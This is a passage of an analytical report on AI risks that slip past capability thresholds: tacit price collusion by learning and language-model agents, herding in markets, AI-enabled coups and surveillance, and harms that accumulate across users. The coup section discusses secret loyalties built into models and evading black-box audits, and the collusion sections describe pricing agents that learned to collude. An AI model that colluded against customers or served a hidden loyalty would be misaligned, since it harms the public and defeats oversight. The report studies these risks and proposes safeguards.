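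The program may still rate undercutting at $420,000 because of its early experience. But if the other estimates have stopped changing, seven such price wars lower this rating below $400,000, and the program stops undercutting. It has no concept of a cartel and has learned only that price cuts turn out badly. The programs could instead have settled on low fares, so the example shows how collusion can arise but not how often it does.

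Calvano and colleagues tested how often it does. They ran 1,000 simulated sessions in which two programs of this kind competed, using a method called Q-learning. Each program started with no information about the market, chose among 15 prices, and stored only the previous period's prices.

To measure the result, they used an index of profit gain:

profit-gain index = (observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

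An index of 0 means the sellers make what they would under competition, and 1 means they do as well as a single monopolist would. If the ferry companies average $17,000 a day, the index is (17 − 10) ÷ (20 − 10), or 0.7. In the main experiment, the index was 0.85, and it stayed between 0.7 and 0.9 when the researchers changed how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented.

High profits alone don't prove collusion, because the programs might have been bad at pricing. Calvano and colleagues therefore forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and prices usually took five to seven periods to recover. In more than 95% of cases, the forced cut lost money for the program that made it. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so that they couldn't punish a price cut, profits fell almost to the competitive level. These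 results are good evidence that the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

However, the programs learned extremely slowly, taking an average of 850,000 periods to settle with a moderate amount of experimentation. That would be more than 2,300 years for a ferry company that changed its fares once a day, but less than two years if it changed them every minute.

### Collusion between trading programs

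Dou and colleagues moved the experiment to a financial market. In each period, two trading programs receive an asset's true value, while a market maker sets the price and can only infer that value from incoming orders. If the programs trade heavily on their information, the price moves close to the true value and leaves them little profit. They make more money together if both hold back, but each can earn more by trading more while the other holds back.

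The programs learned to hold back in two ways, depending on how much other people traded at random. When there was little random trading, each program could tell fairly well from the price whether the other had stopped holding back. The programs punished this by trading aggressively for a while, much as the ferry programs punished a fare cut.

When there was a lot of random trading, the price revealed too little for this to work, but the programs still traded cautiously because of a flaw in how they learn. If a program trades aggressively and loses a lot of money through bad luck, it gives the strategy a very low rating and stops using it, so the rating is never corrected. If good luck makes the rating too high, the program keeps using the strategy, and later results eventually bring the rating down. Aggressive strategies therefore tend to disappear even when they are good. Dou and colleagues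 call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

On average, the programs made higher profits than they would have by competing, at every level of random trading. The more they colluded, the less accurate prices became and the harder it was for others to trade without moving the price.

Collusion that comes from a learning flaw is particularly difficult for regulators because there are no threats or punishments to find. Calvano and colleagues might not call it collusion, because they reserve the word for high prices that sellers maintain by rewarding and punishing one another. The profit-gain index cannot distinguish between the two kinds.

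Training was also much slower than in the pricing experiment. The sessions took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, so two programs trading once a second would need at least seven months. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but the program would learn to cooperate with a simulated rival, which may not behave like the real one.

### Language models that set prices

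Language models don't need this training, because their training data already includes a great deal about business. Fish and colleagues tested GPT-4 in a market very similar to the one Calvano and colleagues used. Two agents set prices for 300 periods and could see each other's past prices but had no other contact. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and did not mention collusion or that the competitor was a computer.

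Prices rose well above the competitive level, and the wording of the instructions made a large difference. Agents whose instructions repeated the importance of profit earned almost as much as a monopolist would. When agents were also told that a lower price usually means more sales, they charged less, but still more than competitive sellers would.

Fish and colleagues looked for the reason in the plans the agents wrote for themselves. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether these plans affected prices, the researchers returned to earlier points in the experiment and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices.

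In February 2026, the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2. Customers paid an average price of 1.79, about 22% more than the competitive price of 1.47. The monopoly price was 1.92. The two studies used nearly the same market, so their results can go in one table. The indexes for the language models are calculated from the average profits that Fish and colleagues report.

| Sellers | Number | Profit-gain index |
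|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 2 | 0.85 |
| Q-learning programs | 3 | 0.64 |
| Q-learning programs | 4 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4, instructions stress profit | 2 | Close to 1 |
| GPT-4, instructions mention that lower prices sell more | 2 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2, instructions stress profit | 2 | 0.43 |

The newer model colluded less than GPT-4 under the same instructions, so this comparison is not evidence that collusion gets worse as models improve. But it still took only 300 periods to collude, which is less than a year if prices are set daily.

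Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, found that this kind of collusion breaks down easily. In their experiments, open-source language models raised prices 22% above the competitive level when the sellers were alike. The increase fell to 10% when one seller was more patient than the other, and to 7% when one had better data. Adding more competitors broke up the collusion, as did pairing a language model with a Q-learning program. However, collusion between a large and a small language model was quite stable, with one leading and the other following.

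How a company sets up its pricing agent can also affect whether prices stay high. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market in which two sellers offer identical goods and the cheaper one gets every customer. Among older learning programs, 25 of 28 pairings ended up near competitive prices after ten million periods. Language-model agents kept prices high when they chose a new price every period and saw the full history of both sellers' prices. When they worked from summaries and updated their pricing plan only every 25 periods, competition drove their prices down.

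Bichler and colleagues also found that a mixture of agents doesn't guarantee competition. One agent might set a high price while the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers, which could keep both prices above cost. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on the finding by Keppo and colleagues that differences between sellers break up collusion.

Collusion is only one of several possible explanations when a market of AI agents fails to reach a competitive price. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) tested language models in double auctions, where buyers and sellers both post offers, and found that the models approached the competitive price less reliably than people do.

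### Whether the simulations apply to real markets

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Aaron Brown (2025) argues that "collusion" is the wrong word because it means having a secret agreement, while Dou and colleagues say that their programs had no agreement, communication or intent. Bichler and colleagues also avoid the word because of its legal meaning. Brown has a point about the law, since a court that requires an agreement won't find one. But customers who pay 22% too much are harmed equally whether or not anyone planned it.

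A more damaging objection is that the simulated markets are too simple, usually with two sellers, steady demand and no new competitors. Real sellers differ in their costs, data and software, and experiments by Keppo and colleagues suggest that such differences strongly affect collusion. But Calvano and colleagues found that collusion persisted, somewhat weakened, when costs differed and when demand changed randomly.

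Fish and colleagues report that Delta and Virgin Atlantic have begun to use generative AI tools for pricing, and that the share of pricing jobs that involve AI has grown more than tenfold since 2010. They also cite research which found that firms that adopted AI pricing raised their markups faster. Collusion could explain this, but so could software that is better at finding out what customers will pay. The simulations show that collusion without communication is possible, and fairly easy with language models, but they provide little evidence of how common it is.

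### Many firms and few models

Financial regulators worry more about many firms relying on the same few AI suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from many countries, called this a key vulnerability in 2024, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB issues fourth AI report* (2025). A year later, the FSB's *Monitoring adoption of artificial intelligence and related vulnerabilities in the financial sector* (2025) reported that global technology providers were gaining control of more of the AI supply chain.

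Suppose 100 funds each have a 10% chance of selling their shares after a certain kind of bad news. If they decide independently, about ten will sell, and the chance that 30 or more sell is less than one in a million. If they all follow the same model and it reacts identically for each fund, there is a 10% chance that all 100 sell at once. Testing a single fund would show a 10% chance of selling in both cases, so it would not reveal the risk of many funds selling together.

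Real funds would behave less alike than this, because they give their models different instructions and data. But *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of research on AI traders, warns that similar training data and reasoning could lead agents towards similar strategies.

The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning* reports that three cloud companies provide 73% of the AI infrastructure that financial firms use. An outage at one of these companies could stop many firms from trading. But even if the figure is right, it does not show that the firms use similar models, because firms that rent computers from the same company can run quite different models on them.

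The Bank of England has begun to study the problem. In April 2026, its Financial Policy Committee concluded that firms had not yet adopted AI in ways that threaten the whole financial system, but that this was changing quickly. The committee asked for work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is running simulations and will test for herding. The Bank disclosed this after a parliamentary committee accused it of taking a "wait-and-see" approach.

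Regulators have since drawn more attention to other dangers. The Bank's July 2026 stability report highlighted a possible stock market bubble, cyberattacks and the debts of AI companies (Taaffe-Maguire, 2026, *Financial stability at risk from artificial intelligence*). Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank and the FSB, focused on cyberattacks and borrowing in an August letter to the G20 (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). Regulators seem to be preparing for herding by AI agents but not to have seen it yet.

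### Collusion and crashes against the five tests

Price collusion passes OpenAI's plausibility test, since researchers have produced it repeatedly. It may also meet the severity threshold. If agents raised prices by 10% on goods that would otherwise cost $2 trillion a year, customers who bought the same amount would pay an extra $200 billion. But most of that money would go to the sellers, and OpenAI does not explain whether a transfer from customers to companies counts as economic damage.

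A developer could measure collusion by running every new model through the same simulated market and publishing its profit-gain index. But the index might be a poor measure of real harm, because the same model can compete or collude depending on how customers set it up and who their competitors are. Herding is even harder to measure, as the example of the 100 funds shows.

Collusion is a borderline case on the net-new test. Calvano and colleagues published their results in 2020, so programs that could collude without communicating already existed at OpenAI's 2021 baseline. But a small shop could not have used them, because they took hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. With a language model, it could reach a similar outcome within months and without hiring a programmer.

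The best precedent for a sudden crash is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. At its lowest point that day, the Dow Jones index of American shares was down almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, and much of the drop happened within minutes. The index recovered about two-thirds of the loss by the end of the day. Computer programs did much of the trading, and *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) cites the crash as an example of algorithmic trading making a fall in prices worse.

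Another crash like that one would not be net new, because the first happened eleven years before OpenAI's baseline and without any language models. A crash would be net new only if AI made it much larger or let someone cause it who couldn't have before. Herding could plausibly make a crash larger if agents working for millions of small investors all sold at once.

The flash crash meets the last test because it was instantaneous, and OpenAI's wording requires only that harm be instantaneous or irremediable. But the crash was remediable, since prices recovered, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators introduced automatic pauses for individual shares whose prices move too fast. A half-hour drop in share prices is also a poor measure of economic damage. A 1% fall in a $50 trillion stock market removes $500 billion of value, and falls of that size happen on many ordinary days.

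A worse crash might be harder to reverse. A trading pause gives people time to notice a mistake, but it would help less if thousands of agents shared a mistaken belief and resumed selling afterwards. Banks that failed during the panic would also stay closed when prices recovered. This version of the danger comes closest to passing all five tests, though it depends on a chain of events that nobody has yet observed.

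Price collusion meets this test less well, because it builds up slowly and a company can replace its pricing software. Replacing the software helps only if someone notices the collusion, which Calvano and colleagues say is notoriously hard to detect from market outcomes. Still, overpaying for a ferry ticket is not the sort of harm that only halting a release could have prevented.

### What a developer and a regulator can each see

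A model's developer knows which companies use the model and may be able to read their agents' reasoning. It could notice, for example, that two competing ferry companies use the same model and that both agents are writing plans to avoid a price war. If one company used another developer's model, neither developer would see both agents' plans. Developers also don't usually know what a competitive fare would be, so they couldn't easily tell whether fares rose because of collusion or because of fuel costs.

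A regulator can demand records from every company in a market and compare prices before and after the companies adopted AI. In a crash, exchanges can stop all trading within seconds, whichever models the traders use. But a regulator may not know that 100 funds depend on the same model, because each fund may report a different software supplier whose product is built on that model.

Regulators are better placed than developers to stop these harms. If a developer refused to release a model because its agents colluded in a simulation, it would block thousands of harmless uses, and sellers could switch to an open model. Changing a model already in use is also risky, because every trading agent built on it would start to behave differently on the same day.

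Keppo and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could restrict data sharing between sellers and encourage them to use different algorithms. Bichler and colleagues think auditors should examine how a company has deployed its agent as well as the model and its prompt. Both recommendations concern the companies that use AI more than those that develop it. The same is true of the 12 sound practices for adopting AI the Financial Stability Board has drawn up for financial institutions, according to its *Promoting global financial stability through strong financial sector policies*.

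Developers still have information that regulators need. A developer could test each new model in several kinds of set-up, publish its profit-gain index for each, and warn customers which set-ups tend to raise prices. It could also tell regulators confidentially how many trading firms depend on each of its models. Neither measure would require a capability threshold or delay a release.

Britain's Critical Third Parties regime could help with this because it gives regulators powers over outside suppliers that the financial system depends on. By April 2026, the government had not placed any company under the regime, and Meg Hillier, chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee, complained that the powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). The Treasury expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year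 but would not say which companies it was considering.

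## AI help in seizing or concentrating power

AI could help a head of state, a company or a small group gain or keep power that nobody else can check. Regulators can discipline a trading firm because they have authority over it, but no regulator, court or electorate could correct a misuse of that unchecked power.

A company that dominates a country's AI market may overcharge its customers, but the danger here begins when it can ignore a court that fines it or a legislature that tries to break it up. This danger also differs from an AI system taking control for itself, because people give the orders and the AI carries them out, though one could lead to the other. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, a commenter argues that anyone attempting such a coup would probably make it very easy for a misaligned system to seize power, since the plotter would have to trust the AI and could not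 easily use people to control it.

A group could seize control of existing institutions, grow rich enough to bypass them, or stop most people from understanding what is happening, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours. A coup is the most sudden of these routes, and researchers have described it in the most detail.

### The argument about coups

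*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. It argues that such AI could replace the people whose cooperation rulers have always needed, that someone could make it loyal to one person, and that a few people might have sole access to the best systems.

Even dictators depend on others. Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can resign, and employees can talk to journalists. AI workers might do none of these things, and the researchers estimate that the largest AI company could run between one million and ten billion copies of a human-level system by 2030. The range is wide partly because nobody knows how much computation a human brain performs.

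Davidson and colleagues argue that competition between states will push generals to hand armies over to machines, even though generals have good reasons not to. They also argue that a plotter would not need the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981.

These examples support the argument less than they seem to. If ten soldiers can be enough, stable democracies must be protected by something other than a shortage of soldiers. The small coups worked because the rest of the army stood aside, and plotters in a stable democracy expect that it won't. A few hundred loyal robots would not change this by themselves. The plotter would also have to disable the other forces, perhaps by hacking them, or convince their commanders that the coup had already succeeded. In one of the researchers' scenarios, plotters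 attempt the latter by hacking an AI adviser that most officers use and having it tell them all at once that resistance is pointless.

AI systems can help someone seize power only if they obey that person. Davidson and colleagues imagine a government that trains military AI to follow both the law and the head of state, without specifying which takes priority. Engineers could train it to refuse illegal orders, but in a constitutional crisis the authorities disagree about what is legal. Suppose a president orders drones to surround the parliament and cites an emergency law. A colonel who doubted the order could call a judge or watch the news, but the drones may have only the information that the president's staff give them. The staff could also test thousands of legal arguments on a copy of the system until they found one that made it comply.

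A system could also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve its owner while advancing someone else's interests. It would pursue those interests flexibly, like a spy, whereas a hidden trigger sets off only one planned action. The head of an AI company could order the company's AI researchers to build the loyalty into the next generation of models. Those models would then pass it on to their successors, and eventually to systems that an army buys.

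Davidson and colleagues concede that it would currently be very difficult to give a prominent model a secret loyalty without anyone noticing, and that detection methods will improve. They worry that outside auditors may have weaker AI than the company they audit, and less access to its models and data. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) partly supports this concern. Auditors who could only question deliberately disloyal test models usually missed the loyalty, while checks of the training data reliably found the examples that had caused it. This is a better argument for giving auditors the training data than for believing that secret loyalties are undetectable.

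The premise about sole access depends on how quickly rivals catch up. Davidson and colleagues report that each year the cost of developing the most advanced models grows 2.5-fold, while the computing power needed to match a given model falls by a factor of three. If a leading model costs $100 million to train, a rival could match it two years later for about $11 million, but the newest model would then cost $625 million. Rivals can therefore keep matching older models, while fewer companies can afford to develop the most advanced ones.

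The number of developers has grown so far. In one dataset the researchers cite, the most expensive models came from four groups before 2020 and from more than twenty afterwards. They expect the number to fall once AI can do AI research. Davidson puts a 40% chance on software improvements alone producing three years' worth of progress in the first four months, which would turn a short lead into a huge one. That figure is a judgement about something that hasn't happened, and 80,000 Hours notes that such a surge may never come or may not last.

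Anthropic's Claude Mythos was a small test of what happens when one company has sole access to a powerful model. In 2026, Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release publicly and gave it to selected partners, including Apple, Google and JP Morgan Chase, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos* calls this sensible but points out that it let one private company decide who could protect themselves. The post also predicted that other developers would soon catch up. That seems to have been right, since OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity that September. Even so, a few months of sole access might be enough for someone plotting a coup.

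Access could also narrow within a company. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes an executive and a few trusted researchers who have unrestricted use of an unreleased system and gradually begin using it for their own ends. Other employees might notice and object, but fewer would be there to do so if AI had taken over most of the research.

The danger does not require all three premises to be true. An army that deployed AI loyal to its commander would be dangerous even if every country had equally good AI. A group with far better hacking tools than anyone else could take over machines even if they were loyal to the state.

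### Surveillance and repression

A government can use AI to strengthen its control without a coup. It may have laws against dissent that it enforces only occasionally because it lacks the staff, and AI can do some of that work. This is already happening, so the evidence for it is much better than the evidence about AI-assisted coups.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations that the company had stopped since December 2025, including systems that people had built with Claude to identify and monitor dissidents. The Tribune's *Spying, bioweapons, surveillance* counts nine surveillance cases. In one, two Iranian units with 16 Claude accounts claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year. They also analysed 155,216 tweets to identify 39 opposition accounts. According to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report* (2026), operators suspected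 of links to the Chinese state used Claude to compile dossiers on Catholic cardinals, Tibetan organisations and leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, and collected floor plans of religious buildings.

A contractor for Mali's security authorities used Claude to design surveillance software. The Standard's *China, Iran among countries that have used AI to aid spying* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that AI now serves "in place of an engineering workforce". The case is a small-scale example of the first premise about coups, since a human engineer might have refused the job or told a reporter about it.

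The Iranian figures also show that AI makes the most difference when a government wants to profile a large population. If an officer needed two hours to write each profile, 6,388 profiles would take about 12,800 hours, or a year's work for seven people, which any security service could manage. Profiling ten million citizens the same way in a year would take about 11,000 people, and few governments could hire that many without anyone noticing.

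China has gone furthest towards surveillance on that scale. *China’s censorship and surveillance were already intense. AI is turbocharging those systems* (Yeung, 2025) describes a report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which receives money from the Australian and other governments. The institute found that Chinese authorities use AI to predict demonstrations and monitor prisoners' moods, and it cites estimates of up to 600 million surveillance cameras. Large cities are experimenting with these tools, but many rural areas lack the infrastructure. The May edition of HRIC's *Digital Rights Report* (2026) describes a leaked police platform for tracking foreigners, which had recorded a British newspaper's former correspondent 78 times at one intersection. The platform appeared to be a demonstration version, but the data were real.

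Some projects are less advanced than the headlines suggest. Business Standard's *China developing AI tool to predict who could pose political risk* reports that Geedge Networks, a Chinese company, has been trying to predict who will become a dissident. The work seems to be at the research stage, and American limits on chip exports appear to have slowed it. *Iran's new AI surveillance network raises fears of crackdown* (Vilches Arguello, 2026) describes a platform that Iran launched in November with the Basij, a militia responsible for domestic security. Officials say the platform will help deliver social services. Critics fear that the Basij will use it to find opponents, but nobody has yet shown that the Basij has done so.

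In other cases, it is hard to tell what AI contributed. A Russian court restricted a pensioner's freedom for three years because he had written "No to War" on buildings. Global Voices' *How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (2026) reports that he was identified from surveillance footage, but not whether software or a police officer recognised his face. Victims also often take serious risks when they report abuses, according to *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026). The known cases therefore probably overrepresent governments that used American chatbots, whose developers could see what those governments were doing.

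Democracies buy similar tools. British police have acquired facial recognition technology that Israeli intelligence used in Gaza, and plan to deploy 50 machines to look for people on a watchlist, according to Global Voices' *The Chinese lesson on the human rights approach to AI* (2026). Whether this amounts to repression depends on who is put on the watchlist and whether a court can remove them, not on how well the software recognises faces.

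### Why a capability threshold misses the danger

Suppose two countries buy the same model to control their military drones. One requires three officials from different branches of government to approve any operation in the capital, while the other requires only the president's order. The model scores the same on every test in both countries, but only the second has made it much easier for its president to stage a coup.

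Safety frameworks also mostly address threats from outside the company, such as the novice in OpenAI's biological threat model. An outsider has to get around a model's refusals, but an executive might not have to, because developers keep versions for internal research that rarely refuse requests. Security against theft also does not stop an executive who has permission to use the model. At OpenAI, the leaders with the best opportunity to misuse a model also approve or reject its safeguards.

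Some of the usual safeguards could increase the danger. Limiting a model that is very good at hacking to trusted users keeps it away from criminals, but also gives those users an advantage over everyone else. The partners with access to Mythos had this advantage.

Capability tests are still useful because a model that could help with a coup would probably reach existing thresholds in cybersecurity or AI research first. A framework could use those thresholds to trigger access rules, such as requiring a second person's approval before anyone runs the model.

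### What companies have promised

Neither OpenAI nor Google lists the seizure of power as a threat domain. California's SB 53 has an oversight condition that excludes much AI-assisted fraud and might also exclude a coup that a general directed closely.

The companies' rules for their models come closer to addressing this risk than their safety frameworks do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes red-line principles against using its models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". These are commitments about what OpenAI will allow as well as how a model should answer. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the character and values it wants the model to have. Under it, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic makes the request, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*.

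That article, in the *California Law Review*, objects that the constitution does not govern the models Anthropic supplies to the US Department of Defense. It quotes Anthropic's statement that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit this constitution". The military models, which matter most in the argument about coups, may have their own rules, but outsiders can't check unpublished rules.

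A rule against illegitimate power also requires the model to judge who is legitimate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company does not train models to obey or refuse instructions according to its own view of what is good for society, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". If armies and ministries depended on a model that refused orders from leaders it considered illegitimate, the company that trained it would have great political power. The rule is safer when it is narrow and refers to something outside the company, such as a court's ruling.

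In *The Code Is Not the Law*, Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) argue that Anthropic's constitutional language risks obscuring who holds power over the model and who is accountable for it. *The Enlightened Absolutists* makes the related point that real constitutions restrain rulers by dividing power and attaching consequences to its abuse. A company that writes its own constitution and can rewrite it has made a useful promise but has not divided its power.

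### Seizure of power against the five tests

Of OpenAI's five tests, a seizure of power most clearly meets the last, that the harm be instantaneous or irremediable. A coup can be over in hours, and the people who would normally reverse it may no longer be able to. Davidson and colleagues think that the coup's leaders could stay in power indefinitely if they no longer depended on human supporters.

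Whether AI help in seizing power passes the net-new test depends on how the risk is described. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, so coups in general are not new, but a coup by one person without human supporters, in a country with strong institutions, would be.

A bloodless coup would probably not meet the severity test, because political damage alone does not count, but violent repression afterwards could. Vilches Arguello reports that, by some estimates, Iranian security forces killed more than 30,000 people in a crackdown in January 2026. But Iran has long had human forces willing to repress protests, so deaths on that scale don't by themselves show that AI has added anything.

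Plausibility is harder to judge because, although surveillance with AI is well documented, the coup scenarios depend on systems that do not exist and on decisions that armies have not yet made. Measurability is the criterion this danger meets least well, since a developer can test a model's hacking skill but not the strength of a country's courts. OpenAI could therefore defend not setting a capability threshold for it, but would find it harder to defend having no rule about which of its executives can use an unreleased model and who must approve that use.

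### Access, transparency and law

Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing powerful AI with several independent groups, so that no single group has an overwhelming advantage. But giving more people access can make misuse more likely unless several of them must agree to each use. Suppose five officials can each use a powerful hacking system alone, and each independently has a 10% chance of being willing to use it against the government's opponents. The chance that at least one is willing is 41%, compared with 10% if only one official had access. If every use requires two of the five to agree, the chance that enough are willing falls to about 8%. If it requires three, the chance is less than 1%.

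Joint approval therefore seems the better rule for dangerous abilities such as hacking, and wide sharing the better rule for general help with strategy and analysis, because opponents can use that help to defend themselves. Joint approval would protect much less if a president had appointed all five approving officials for their loyalty. Buying military AI from several suppliers also provides little protection if they all built their products with the same company's model.

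Transparency helps people notice a problem early. Developers could disclose how they use their computing power and what their unreleased models can do. They could also take a digital fingerprint of each model, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the weights, and store copies of the code in several places. An auditor could then detect later tampering, but not a loyalty already in the model when the company took the fingerprint. Disclosure works only if somebody has the power to act on it, and a government can refuse to disclose on national security grounds.

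Laws and contracts can supply that power. A legislature could forbid officials to use government AI for partisan purposes, and an AI company's contract could limit what an army does with its model. Davidson and colleagues point out that a government cannot change such a contract on its own. They accept that a determined leader might remove many of these protections, but think some leaders would seize power only if it were easy, so making it harder would still prevent some attempts.

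Their recommendations are for democracies. A law against political surveillance does little to restrain a government that controls the courts. The main restraints on such a government come from outside the country. Developers can close accounts, as Anthropic did, and other governments can restrict exports of advanced chips. Neither restraint is likely to last, because a security service can switch to an open model that no company monitors, and China is trying to free its AI companies from dependence on American chip designs.

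## Harms that build up across many users

AI products can do great harm that nobody intends. In an accumulating harm, each instance is small or rare, but the total becomes large because very many people use the product or because the effect continues for years. Doctors would soon notice if a terrorist's virus killed 6,000 people, and they could look for one cause, but if a chatbot contributed to 6,000 deaths in a year across a hundred countries, each would look like an isolated tragedy, and perhaps nobody would ever count them together.

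Some of these harms add up, so doubling the number of users doubles the number of victims, while others interact with each other. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a critical event sets off a catastrophe.

### Five in a million

OpenAI reported about 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. Suppose a chatbot with that many users causes death or grave injury to five in every million over a year. This rate is invented, and nobody knows the real one. The total would be 6,000 people, which would count as severe harm by OpenAI's standard of thousands killed or gravely injured. With 10 million users, the same chatbot would harm 50 people. Its abilities are the same in both cases, so a capability threshold would give the same result for both.

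Testing before release would almost certainly miss the harm. A developer would have to follow about 600,000 users for a year to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case. One case would prove little, because the same harm happens to people who never use a chatbot. If 100 people in a million would have suffered the harm anyway, the chatbot raises that number to 105. A randomised trial would need more than 60 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

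A large audience multiplies benefits too. If the same chatbot kept ten people in a million from harming themselves, it would protect 12,000 people while harming 6,000, and a study of average effects would show that it helps. OpenAI's definition of severe harm doesn't mention offsetting benefits, so it is unclear whether the harm to the 6,000 would still count as severe.

### Emotional reliance

Research on this kind of harm has focused mainly on emotional reliance, or attachment to a chatbot at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations to find signs such as loneliness or affectionate language. They compared randomly chosen users of ChatGPT's voice mode with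 "power users", who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. A small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of the emotional signs, so an average over all users would largely hide the people most at risk. Of the 4,076 survey respondents, only a minority in either group considered ChatGPT a friend.

The same researchers also ran a randomised trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In it, 981 people used GPT-4o for 28 days, with instructions to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot ended the trial lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other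 people, even after adjusting for their starting scores.

This doesn't show that heavy use caused the loneliness, because the researchers didn't assign how long anyone talked. A participant whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore talked to the chatbot more. On average, participants became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the month, but the trial had no group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain either change.

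The trial is better evidence about design. For a given amount of use, people who talked to either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed, though the advantage faded with heavy use. This comparison isn't fully random, because the researchers adjusted for time spent, which the assigned mode affected. People assigned the engaging voice used it for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for those assigned text chat. The heaviest user in the trial averaged under 28 minutes a day, so the results are little evidence about someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every night.

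*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people closer to that description, users of the role-playing service Character.AI, for about a year. Sustained companionship predicted lower well-being, and reduced contact with other people seemed to explain the link. But the researchers observed how people chose to use the service and did not assign that use, and only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts statistically, which helps but can't show what happened to the people who didn't answer.

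Other evidence casts doubt on whether AI companions are inherently addictive. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a 21-day trial that assigned 183 people either to chat daily with a companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming. The paper also cites an audit in which five of six companion apps used tactics such as guilt appeals when people tried to say goodbye. These tactics significantly increased engagement. Companionship itself may therefore be less of a problem than the tactics companies use to prolong it.

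### Baseline tests outside the framework

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of users show signs of distress each week. The last column of the table applies those rates to 1.2 billion users.

| Possible sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 |
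| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million |

These estimates include many people who would have been in distress anyway, some of whom may have turned to ChatGPT because of it, so they don't measure how many people ChatGPT harmed. The estimates are also uncertain, as OpenAI acknowledges, because the signs are so rare. Suppose that 500 users in a million really show signs of psychosis or mania. A detector that finds 400 of them and wrongly flags three in every 10,000 other users will flag about 700 people, or 0.07%, including about 300 by mistake.

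OpenAI retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 clinicians. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline tests, the standard safety checks it runs on new models. In the emotional reliance test, an AI grader checks whether the model's answers break the company's policies on unhealthy attachment, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 sensitive conversations*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* reports that the emotional reliance score rose from 51% for the August model to 98% for the October model, and the mental health score rose from 27% to 93%.

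OpenAI chose difficult conversations for these tests, so a score of 27% does not mean the August model handled most real conversations badly. The improvement may look larger than it was, because OpenAI used the same guides to teach the model and to track its performance. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

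A more basic limitation is that the tests measure what a model writes, not how the user is doing a month later. They are also not part of the Preparedness Framework, and OpenAI announced them without setting a score that a model must reach before release.

### What the lawsuits can show

Families have sued OpenAI over harms they say developed through long use. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes lawsuits that a San Francisco court is handling together. Five of the eight cases in the original consolidation request are wrongful-death claims concerning people aged 16 to 48. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 more complaints from two days in October, eight of them from state attorneys general.

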